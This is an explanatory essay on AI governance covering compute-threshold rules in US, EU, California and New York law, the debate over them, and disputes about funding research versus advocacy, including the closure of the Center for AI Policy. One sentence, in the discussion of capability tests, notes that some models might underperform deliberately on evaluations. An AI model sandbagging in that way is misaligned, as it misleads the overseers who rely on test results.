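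Fellows' work is the hardest to assess. A Horizon fellow's memo to a senator is normally confidential, the senator takes responsibility for the decision, and a good fellow may help the public most by persuading the office to drop a bad clause before anyone outside sees it. Open Philanthropy could count how many fellows stayed in government or ask their supervisors whether they were useful, but neither would show whether the resulting policy was better. That depends partly on whether the people giving the advice knew what to recommend.

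## From research idea to legal rule: computing-power thresholds

In 2023, sorting models by training compute to decide which ones needed government attention was one of the few measures AI governance researchers were ready to recommend. Forecasters had studied compute to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, and officials could measure it. In early 2022, a reader of Sam Clarke's post had doubted that any idea in the field had yet gone all the way from strategy to implementation, but less than two years later a presidential order included training compute.

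### How to estimate training compute

To train a language model, developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and have the model predict each one. After seeing how wrong the predictions were, the computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each token it performs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and about four more to work out the adjustments. The usual estimate is therefore

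training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

where FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that most AI training uses. The European Union's threshold is 10^25 and the American order's was 10^26, so this model is 3.6 times over the European line and a little over a third of the way to the American one. With the same number of parameters, its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to cross the American line.

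Compute can also be estimated from the hardware used. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculated that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, training the model above would take 10,000 chips 19 weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. Someone who knows how many chips a developer rented, and for how long, can use this method to check the developer's own figure. Heim and Koessler, who were both at GovAI, estimated that renting enough newer chips would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

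### From forecasts to the 2023 executive order

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012. Two years later Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy estimated how much compute might be enough to train transformative AI and when a developer might be able to afford it. She based the compute estimate partly on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. More trend studies appeared in 2022, including one by Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET. Heim and Koessler write that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, developers would take about 20 months to reach a threshold set at ten times the largest existing training run.

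Compute is also practical to regulate. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons: outsiders can detect it, governments can deny it to particular users, it can be measured, and its supply chain is concentrated. Data and algorithms are much easier to copy and hide.

Proposals to regulate by compute appeared only months before the first rule. In a list from April 2023, Muehlhauser suggested a threshold at the amount of compute $1 billion could buy. That July, Markus Anderljung of GovAI and his co-authors proposed rules for frontier models and discussed using compute to identify those models. Janet Egan and Heim suggested requiring large compute providers to check their customers' identities. They all agreed on measuring compute but had no shared threshold. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $1 billion would have bought about 1.4 × 10^27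 operations, 14 times the threshold the White House chose.

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, which RAND helped write, required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

The order relied mainly on the information-gathering section of the Defense Production Act. The Commerce Department had mostly used that section for one-off surveys and had last surveyed the AI sector in 1994, according to LawAI. The department said it was requiring reports by 29 January 2024, but it had not published a rule with the details when LawAI wrote its memorandum. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. The first compute threshold in American policy may therefore have covered hardly any models in its first year, and it ended when Trump revoked the order in January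 2025.

### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can try to show that a model above the threshold is safe enough to be exempt, and the Commission can apply the same rules to a model below it for other reasons, such as how many businesses use it.

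These duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU amended the Act in May 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, the amendments dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

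California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use the American figure of 10^26 operations, but New York's legislature first passed a version that also considered cost. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and used more than $100 million of compute. It also covered cheaper models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, with a cost threshold of $5 million.

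At Heim and Koessler's prices, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years, so the cost threshold would have risen in compute terms without anyone amending the law. The distillation clause would have covered models trained with about 7 × 10^24 operations, a fourteenth of the general compute threshold.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace the cost thresholds with a revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This version counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later improvement of the model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It has no distillation clause, so a developer could train a small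 model from scratch on a large model's answers and stay outside the law. The first version would have partly closed this gap.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Additional test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Commission may add or exempt models | Applies; enforceable since August 2026 |
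| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

New York opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November 2026, and an Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). But in December 2025 Trump had ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

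### Hooker's case against fixed thresholds

The best-known criticism came in July 2024 from Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Hooker (2024) pointed out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 rather than some other number. To justify its number, a government would have to predict how much compute makes a model able to do something dangerous. The forecasting literature had given officials a unit of measurement, but researchers were bad at making such predictions.

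Hooker also argued that any threshold would lose its meaning as developers found better data, training methods and model designs. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best daily score among those with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. If such improvements halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model as capable as one that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, and a threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

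Some of Hooker's examples are weaker than they look because they compare models by number of parameters, and compute also depends on the amount of training text. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But Meta trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. The usual formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Llama used about a fifth as much compute.

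Her most durable objection is that training compute leaves out the computing done each time someone uses a model. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and keep the best. Both Hooker and her critics cite an estimate that techniques applied after the main training run can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20 would. Even a fivefold gain would make the 400-billion-parameter model above perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26 operations, but its legally counted compute would remain well below the American threshold.

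Within months of Hooker's essay, OpenAI and its competitors were selling models designed to reason at length. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the use of training-compute thresholds, because users could make a model below the threshold as powerful as those above it by running it with more compute. This has limits, since a model as capable as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times its normal running compute. Counting running compute toward the threshold would be difficult because a model's legal status would then depend on how each customer used it. The paper suggests that a second, lower training threshold for some systems might save the approach.

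The order's threshold for biological models had problems within a year. One model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than earlier models. Hooker noticed that a developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences to less than half of the training data. The model would then face only the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher.

### Compute as a first filter

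Heim and Koessler accept many of these facts. They call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", because it predicts a model's average error, which predicts its abilities, which predict the danger, and each step is imprecise. They still think it is good enough for choosing which developers to question. It is easy to calculate, developers can estimate it before training starts, and with a given method they can't reduce it much without making the model worse. A regulator would use the threshold to exclude the great majority of models, then test the rest to decide what precautions each one needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether contamination exceeds a set concentration before it carries out a full risk assessment.

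Another advantage of compute, according to Heim and Koessler, is that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it. But outsiders can't verify a training run they don't know about. Reuel and colleagues mention one proposal to address this with chips that limit or report how many operations they perform.

The small models Hooker cited had mostly caught up with older large ones. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in those models first. This is a good reason to start with the largest training runs, but it is less reassuring about what happens a year or two later, when models trained with less compute can do the same things.

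The filter argument works well for harmless models above the threshold, since their developers lose only some time on tests and paperwork. It does not answer Hooker's concern about dangerous models below the threshold well, because nobody has to run the more careful tests on a model that the first filter misses. Heim and Koessler suggested that regulators could allow for future improvements by setting the threshold about ten times lower. They also expected that techniques applied after training would not let a model skip several generations. Later reasoning models have made that expectation look less certain.

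Even a regulator who agrees with Hooker may not know whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because less compute now produces the same abilities. But better algorithms and cheaper chips also help start-ups and universities cross it, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. A fixed threshold could cover far more models than an agency can examine and still miss some of the dangerous ones.

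### Company size and tested capability

California and New York responded to part of this problem by adding a test of company size. Any developer with a model above 10^26 operations has some duties, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework. Revenue is easy to check, and better algorithms don't make the $500 million figure obsolete. The revenue test also exempts start-ups from the framework requirement if they pass the compute threshold as computing gets cheaper. But it doesn't measure anything about the model itself, the weakness that SB 53's opponents had pointed out.

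The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies its size test in addition to the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" must first be a frontier developer, which means having trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A company with $10 billion in revenue whose models each took 9 × 10^25 operations would have no obligations under the act, regardless of what those models could do.

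Tests of what a model can do measure its danger more directly than computing power does, but Heim and Koessler explain why they would be a poor first filter. Experts disagree about which tests are adequate, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A developer could design a model to do badly on the tests, and some models might underperform deliberately. Results also arrive too late for rules that apply during training, such as requirements for security against theft.

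New York's law uses capability thresholds at a later stage, but lets the companies set them. Each large developer must explain how it defines and assesses the point at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Two companies can therefore both comply while setting different limits for the same danger.

Hooker preferred a threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, combined with an index of several measures of risk. Cohere's policy staff recommended much the same to governments in *The Limits of Thresholds*, along with clearer rules for counting operations. A moving percentile would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a developer might learn whether the law covered its model only after seeing what competitors released that year. If the threshold rose with the industry, it would also exempt models as capable as those it had covered a year earlier.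 Exempting them makes sense only if they have proved safe or society has learned to cope with them.

None of these alternatives prevents developers from using a large model to improve a small one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists distillation and the reuse of existing models among the ways to stay below a threshold. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the main training run, so counting it, as New York's law does, will seldom be enough to bring a model under the law.

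### Who paid for the idea, and who revises it

Biden's order came just under five and a half years after OpenAI's 2018 trend study, about three years after Cotra's forecast, and only six months after Muehlhauser's list. Donors were involved in most of the stages in between. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra and Muehlhauser, set up CSET, and supported GovAI and RAND. OpenAI, a company, produced the 2018 study. This is a fairly strong example of foundational research being used in policy, though the forecasters were trying to predict when transformative AI would arrive and could hardly have promised a donor that their work would lead to a reporting rule.

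Both sides of the later dispute had a stake in it. Cohere develops models, so it had a commercial interest in where regulators set the threshold. Heim had co-written a trend study and a proposal to regulate computing providers before he defended the thresholds. Their arguments should be judged on their merits, but the debate would have benefited from more researchers without such a stake.

In 2024, when American and European rules already included computing-power thresholds, Heim and Koessler described the academic literature on them as "relatively scarce". In *AI governance and strategy*, a list of research that people in the field could take up, Barnard and Robertson described work on how compute governance might fail as neglected. They suggested measuring past gains in algorithmic efficiency and looking for other limits on AI development, such as money or data. Neither had held a research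 post in AI governance, but their outside view agrees with Heim and Koessler's.

The rules assign someone to review the thresholds. Biden's order told the Commerce Department to update them regularly, and Heim and Koessler recommended a check at least every couple of months, but the order was revoked before reviews could become routine. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to change its threshold when technology makes that necessary. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, and they also have to examine models.

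California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions. New York has created an office for this purpose in its Department of Financial Services, and large developers must pay its costs. From January 2028, when the 10^26 figure will be more than four years old, the office will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with any changes it recommends.

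## 2025: the argument that too much money still went to research

Training-compute thresholds became law partly because people with access to the White House and to legislators wanted to use them. Jason Green-Lowe thought most ideas from AI governance research had no such backers. He directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a small Washington group that lobbied Congress for strict AI safety laws. In *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025), a series of seven posts, he urged donors to pay for more advocacy and less research. He believed the field had already wasted one chance to change policy. When Congress became alarmed in the spring of 2023, he wrote, people worried about AI safety had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a network of advocates to promote one.

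Green-Lowe had a financial interest in the question. The main funders had just refused to support his group, and his first post was an appeal for donations to keep it open.

### 3.6 researchers for every advocate

Green-Lowe counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates in US AI governance, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He relied mainly on organisations' public websites and used LinkedIn a little. He classed anyone with a title such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as a researcher, and government relations staff, communications directors and engagement specialists as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to the work they supervised or supported. People who seemed to spend only part of their time on AI governance counted as half.

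He left out government employees, most professors and students, technical alignment researchers, and anyone working for a group that mainly recruits, raises money or runs conferences. He also excluded people who wanted to leave AI entirely to individual companies. He often made a snap judgement about whether someone worked on AI governance from a short biography.

Some of his exclusions lowered the ratio and others raised it. He omitted CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon. He also omitted the research group Epoch AI and several British organisations, although he thought much of the British research applied to the United States. The table uses his figures to show how different choices would have changed the ratio. The last row is his own adjustment, in which he assumes that researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it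 as professionals.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As he gave it | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| With CAIP's ten staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| With Epoch AI's 22 staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| With 64 researchers at three British groups | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Allowing for researchers' own advocacy | about 180 | about 65 | 2.8 |

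Green-Lowe did not publish the list of people and organisations behind the count, so outsiders can't easily check how he classified a particular person. He said some groups preferred to look like mainstream think tanks and others feared attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thought this caution was misguided but didn't want a quarrel about privacy to distract from his argument. He offered to show the list to people with a specific question about it, and said anyone could rebuild it in a few hours.

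Other people have repeated Green-Lowe's figure without making a new count, so their agreement adds little to the evidence. A former CAIP colleague called it conservative and guessed that five to one was more realistic. In 2026 the head of CeSIA, a French think tank, cited the original figure when proposing equal numbers of researchers and advocates, or even three advocates for every researcher.

His categories also fit this dispute badly because they don't separate foundational research from policy development. A lawyer who spends all year drafting AI bills at a think tank probably has the title "fellow" or "policy analyst", so Green-Lowe would have counted her as a researcher, but most people in the debate would call her work policy development. If only a quarter of his 202.5 researchers did foundational research, that would be about 51 people, fewer than the advocates. Donors could have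 moved nearly all their money from foundational research to policy development without changing his ratio. He also left out almost all agency support because he excluded government employees.

The count better supports the narrower claim that few people in the field had the job of talking to decision-makers. Every version of the count in the table has at least 2.8 researchers per advocate, so a few misclassifications wouldn't overturn that claim.

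A headcount doesn't measure how much money each kind of work received. Green-Lowe's former colleague estimated from published grants that less than 2 per cent of AI safety money went to direct advocacy. After allowing for unpublished grants, the colleague thought the share was probably between 1 and 15 per cent. Someone familiar with AI safety funding gave the colleague a best guess of 2.5 per cent, or about $20 million if the total is $800 million a year. That total is uncertain, with estimates from $400 million to $2 billion, and it includes technical research, so it is a poor guide to the balance within governance.

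### Distance from a change in incentives

Green-Lowe believed AI companies released models too quickly because they kept most of the profits and bore little of the risk. He considered AI governance work useful if it helped change those incentives, and he ranked each activity by how many steps it was from changing them.

| Level | Kind of work | Some of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Passing or enforcing a law that penalises reckless developers |
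| 1 | Advocacy | Meeting officials; urging California's attorney general to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company |
| 2 | Drafting | Writing model bills, treaties or company charters; polling; surveying existing laws |
| 3 | Commentary | Arguing over where to set a compute threshold; explaining why governments should monitor compute |
| 4 | Theory | Forecasting AI's economic effects; classifying its risks |

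Green-Lowe put most of the governance research he had seen at level 3 or 4. One example was a 55-page overview of catastrophic AI risks with only about six pages of suggestions, none detailed enough to enact. Another was a 73-page RAND study of whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, biological weapons or geoengineering. It recommended several kinds of further research, but he found nothing in it that a particular official could act on. He also included the economist Daron Acemoglu's prediction that AI would raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by about 0.66 per cent over ten years.

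Green-Lowe thought these pieces of research were excellent but objected that too many people were producing them. A researcher's contribution depends on how many advocates can use it, just as a surveyor's depends on how many builders can use the layout. A surveyor is useful on a site with a thousand builders, but if there are only two people on the site, the second should build too. By Green-Lowe's count, the country had 55.75 advocates, so a researcher would have to make each of them about 1.8 per cent more effective (1 ÷ 55.75) to do as much good as one additional advocate.

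The comparison overlooks how widely research can be reused. A surveyor's plan is useful on only one site, but advocates can use a good paper for years, and civil servants or company staff can read it without an advocate's help. Green-Lowe partly accepted this in a comment. He wrote that the first study of which curable diseases get too little attention could be enormously valuable if a million doctors and nurses could use it. He saw far less value in the 200th study of AI risk if only 60 advocates could use it. His case therefore depends on how much the next paper would add, which the staffing ratio doesn't measure.

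Compute thresholds fit his ranking poorly. The thresholds now in law grew out of work at level 3, where he placed disputes over thresholds, and at level 4, where forecasts of when transformative AI might arrive belong. Drafters and advocates were also needed, as he would have expected, but a donor who refused in 2020 to fund anything above level 2 would have cut off the research they later relied on.

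Green-Lowe also expressed his argument as a formula. The value of the field's work is roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy, so excellent ideas achieve nothing if P is zero. Suppose, very crudely, that quality rises in proportion to the number of researchers and power in proportion to the number of advocates. His actual numbers give

202.5 × 55.75 ≈ 11,300,

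while an even split of the same people gives

129.1 × 129.1 ≈ 16,700,

which is almost half as much again. This supports moving people into advocacy, but only until the two groups are equal. Green-Lowe wanted more advocates than researchers. To get that result from his formula, he needed to show that additional research now improved ideas very little, and he thought a backlog of unused ideas showed exactly that.

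### Eleven orphaned policies

Green-Lowe listed eleven "orphaned" policies, ideas that he believed nobody had worked out in enough detail or promoted to the people who could adopt them.

| Idea | What he thought was missing |
|---|---|
| Companies promise to share extreme profits from AI | Text for a company's charter or bylaws |
| Competing developers get an antitrust waiver to agree on safety standards | A letter for the government's antitrust chief to sign |
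| Developers are liable for harm without proof of negligence | Bills for every state, and test cases in court |
| More AI researchers can move to the United States | Rules on who qualifies and for which visas |
| Developers must carry insurance | The minimum cover, exclusions and a sample policy |
| Congress reserves research grants for AI safety | Amounts, programmes and measures of success |
| Governments share a hotline for AI crises | A staffing plan and a draft agreement |
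| Governments monitor large computing clusters | Inspectors, penalties and the cost of new chip features |
| Countries restrict lethal autonomous weapons | Treaty text and a technically sound limit |
| Companies pledge to follow federal guidance on AI risk | Sample pledges, checklists and scorecards |
| Outside researchers get access to companies' models | A minimum level of access and rules on who gets it |

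"Orphaned" was too strong for some of these. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill, endorsed by CAIP, to require location checks on export-controlled chips, and a few state legislatures had considered changing their liability laws. Green-Lowe acknowledged that he might have missed some work and included some weak ideas, but he wanted to illustrate the size of the backlog.

The backlog is a strong argument for drafting but a weaker one against research, because many of the missing pieces are facts that somebody has to find out. CAIP's own staff had wanted compulsory insurance for developers but never settled on a satisfactory minimum. For autonomous weapons, the AI scientist Stuart Russell had suggested a ban on those weighing less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small devices that hunt people. Green-Lowe noticed that the figure seemed to come from an 1868 declaration on exploding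 musket balls and might not suit modern drones. An engineer would have to find a better figure before a lawyer could write the treaty. In Sam Clarke's terms this is tactics research, so clearing the backlog would require some of the same researchers to study narrower questions.

Green-Lowe gave them similar advice. He suggested that they draft a bill, or at least recommend one policy with numbers, a budget and a named agency. He also suggested that after four weeks on a paper, they spend eight hours trying to get it to somebody with the authority to act on it.

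CAIP had drafted its own model bill, and congressional staff kept asking which department would run the new office it proposed. The obvious candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes voluntary standards, but people there told CAIP that the institute didn't want to enforce anything. CAIP concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, and Senator Mitt Romney proposed the same arrangement in December 2024. Green-Lowe doubted that anyone would have learned of the institute's preference from the academic literature.

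A reader objected that a field should produce many more ideas than it drafts, since some will turn out to be bad. Green-Lowe agreed that five or ten times as many was reasonable, but he objected to people spending five or ten times as long proposing ideas as drafting them, because drafting is harder. He also knew of no organisation that compared the ideas, chose a few and took them through to legislation.

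### Is almost any policy better than none?

Donors had held back from policy before 2022 because they couldn't tell whether many measures would do good or harm. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025), the fourth post in the series, Green-Lowe argued that this was no longer a good reason. He thought radical uncertainty was reasonable in a new field, but researchers now understood why an AI system might seek power or pursue goals its designers never intended. American law did almost nothing to make developers guard against these dangers. He concluded that nearly any safety law would be an improvement, and that Muehlhauser's tentative support for some policies in 2023 should have become firm.

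He supported this with a rough calculation. He valued a human life at $1 million, which he considered conservative. A law with a 0.1 per cent chance of preventing a billion deaths would then be worth

$1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 × 0.001 = $1 trillion.

He estimated that CAIP's proposals would cost the industry about $1 billion a year and the government $60 million.

The calculation assumes that the law couldn't make such a catastrophe more likely. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that the law would cause one, its expected benefit is zero. In his formula, Q would be negative for a harmful policy, and better advocacy would increase the damage. High stakes increase the harm from a bad law as much as the benefit from a good one, so it is still necessary to know whether a law is good or bad.

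Green-Lowe considered several ways regulation might backfire. He doubted that companies would move abroad to escape modest rules, since they already paid heavily to stay in places like Silicon Valley. He thought an audit requirement was unlikely to give large companies a monopoly, because a developer that can spend $1 billion on training can afford $1 million for an audit. These are good answers for audits and whistleblower protection, but they don't help much with visa reform, another policy on his list. He hoped visa reform would widen the American lead over China and make companies feel less rushed, but more AI researchers in the United States might also speed up the development he feared. Muehlhauser had changed his mind about American research subsidies over a similar question.

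A reader of the post replied that advocacy had already backfired. Advocates had taken technical proposals to the Biden administration because it was in power, and when the administration adopted some of them, Republicans turned against a subject they had been fairly neutral on. Green-Lowe doubted that the opposition would last. He said the Republican staff he had met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position.

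He agreed, however, that seeking an executive order with the support of only one party had been careless. The order alone would have reduced the risk only slightly, and he thought the way advocates obtained it made the necessary follow-up laws harder to pass. The reader still thought the order had been useful, because a company that must report bad test results has a reason to avoid them. Green-Lowe then made the narrower claim that bipartisan advocacy was harmless.

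This was a large concession. In the post he had written that people could learn to avoid sounding partisan with about four hours' training. The people who helped with Biden's order were experienced in Washington, and by his own account they still did harm. Their mistake was their choice of strategy, and better research on politics might help people make such choices.

Other readers worried that regulation would send investment to countries with lighter rules, even if American companies stayed where they were. Green-Lowe was willing to accept a small loss of American influence in return for a lower risk of catastrophe. Another reader wanted donors to fund research and advocacy together, because few people are good at both. That reader meant technical research, which Green-Lowe had never proposed to cut.

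The point about skills applies to governance too. Green-Lowe himself said that the best advocates were extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers and that such people were rare among researchers, yet he wanted as many academic researchers as possible to become advocates. Donors could more easily follow his other suggestion, to pay recruiters to find experienced political staff and offer them several years of secure funding.

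### What Open Philanthropy asked applicants for

The largest funder's instructions to applicants are a useful check on Green-Lowe's picture, because they describe the work it wanted to support. In 2024, Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance invited applications in six areas:

- **Technical AI governance:** tools and technical answers that governance needs, such as model evaluations and security standards
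- **Policy development:** government policies in enough detail for officials to debate and carry out
- **Frontier company policy:** practices that leading developers could adopt or that governments could require
- **International AI governance:** ways for major states to cooperate
- **Law:** legal frameworks, liability, antitrust and the drafting of AI policies
- **Strategic analysis and threat modelling:** forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will develop and how it might cause a catastrophe

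Foundational research, as the term was used in 2017, fits most naturally under strategic analysis, one of the six areas on Open Philanthropy's list. The list doesn't show how much money each area received, because Open Philanthropy set no quotas and intended to fund whatever was promising enough.

The funder still wanted research on big questions. The first purpose it gave for research grants was to improve the field's "strategic clarity", and its examples included a study of long-run trends in training compute as well as work on chip supply chains and the law of negligence. But it preferred projects whose results could have important implications for strategy, company policy or government policy. It suggested that applicants ask whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete consequences. That question would have been harder for someone exploring a muddled subject without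 knowing what might come of it, as Carrick Flynn had wanted researchers to do in 2017, than for someone comparing two designs for a licensing scheme.

Open Philanthropy's other preferences favoured established groups too. It looked for a researcher with a good record, a realistic scope, a specific audience and, usually, a think tank or university to host the work. It typically began with grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year and expected other donors to pay for smaller projects. It judged each application on its plan for reducing catastrophic risk, its cost, and the applicant's record, judgement and awareness of what could go wrong.

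Open Philanthropy's description of policy development closely matches Green-Lowe's level 2, so he was wrong if he meant that donors had no interest in drafting. He was right that advocacy was a lower priority, since none of the six areas was about persuading legislators. Groups free to lobby could apply for general support, but Open Philanthropy set a higher standard for unrestricted money than for project funding.

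In October 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that applications had overwhelmed its staff. It kept the programme open until January 2026, but raised the standard for further consideration and warned that it would reject some proposals it would previously have pursued. Strategy researchers, lawyers and advocates could all then lose out because there were too few grantmakers to assess their proposals.

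### The end of the Center for AI Policy

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had political experience. By January 2025 it had ten staff, including former congressional aides. Green-Lowe reported 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. He also said three offices had accepted CAIP's changes to their draft bills, though he wouldn't name them. CAIP's own model bill would have required private safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block a release if an audit was inadequate.

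In 2024 some donors promised CAIP six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. In 2025 its funding fell by more than half. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and several others declined to fund it. In May CAIP had about $150,000 left and was spending $133,000 a month, mostly on salaries, so Green-Lowe appealed to the public. One reader gave $10,000, which covered just over two days of spending. CAIP closed later that year.

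In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe attributed the lack of money for advocacy to grantmakers who came mainly from academic research and assessed applications too informally. In CAIP's case, he thought they had given far too much weight to one co-founder's loss of interest, which he said was mostly for private reasons. No funder had given him a specific criticism. Some eventually told him that other groups were more cost-effective, but couldn't or wouldn't say how they had measured this.

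His former colleague began with a similar view but partly abandoned it after talking to people who knew the funders, and gave more weight to CAIP's own mistakes. CAIP had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. The colleague still believed that donors set too high a standard for advocacy, partly because they feared that a clumsy group would make AI safety a partisan issue.

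A reader of Green-Lowe's appeal suggested that large funders often have private information they are reluctant to publish, so small donors should be wary of a group that all of them have declined to support. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted the funders' judgement if anyone had told him whom CAIP had offended or why its proposals were unrealistic.

A general dislike of advocacy doesn't explain CAIP's closure well. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had backed CAIP and several similar groups, and Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy organisation. CAIP had also raised money easily a year earlier, when it was just as much an advocacy group. Donors must have changed their opinion of either CAIP or Washington. Green-Lowe's account gives some support to both explanations. Some funders had heard from third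 parties that CAIP was a poor use of money, and others no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer. CAIP's legal status made these funders harder to replace, because many foundations and donor-advised funds can't easily support a lobbying group.

The funders haven't published their reasons, so CAIP's own failings remain at least as likely an explanation as a preference for research. CAIP's model bill lost the only people promoting it full-time, and the former colleague knew of no other advocacy group developing a comparable federal law.

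## 2026: larger budgets, policy teams and election spending

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy and the largest funder of AI governance, stopped inviting applications for governance grants on 25 January 2026. Applications had overwhelmed its staff in October 2024. It was happy with the projects it had funded and expected its governance giving to keep growing in 2026, but it wanted its staff to spend more time finding and filling critical gaps in the field. It thought it would probably invite governance proposals again but had not decided when.

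### From reading applications to recruiting founders

Muehlhauser explained the new approach in a May notice seeking more grantmakers. His team still considered proposals and renewed old grants, often with bigger budgets for the groups that had done best. But his staff increasingly decided what the field lacked, outlined an organisation that could supply it and looked for someone to run it. He thought dozens of projects were missing, including a credible scorecard of AI companies, better technology for verifying agreements and more specialised outside auditors. Creating a group takes far more staff time per dollar than choosing among applicants, so the team had to close the request for proposals, though he would rather have had enough staff to do both.

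Muehlhauser estimated that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. If he couldn't fill a post, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. One reader found this hard to believe, because he could name five established groups that could each use another $10 million. The reader had also been a temporary evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose evaluators distribute millions after a month or two of investigation. Muehlhauser replied that a group with a funding gap might be seeking other donors, waiting for his staff to review it, or able to do some good with more money, but too little good to meet his standard.

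The change gave the funder's staff more control over what the field works on. Under the old programme, an outsider could propose a subject that nobody at Coefficient Giving had thought of. When the staff recruit a founder to fill a gap, the founder starts from the staff's view of what is missing. This suits policy development fairly well, since the staff can easily describe a missing auditor or scorecard in advance.

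Outsiders with their own ideas could still apply to a few funders. In 2026, Oliver Habryka announced a new fund, Lightcone Commons, with initial money from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and others. Habryka had criticised near-term policy work as a fund manager in 2019. The new fund planned four rounds a year, using the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method of combining several evaluators' estimates.

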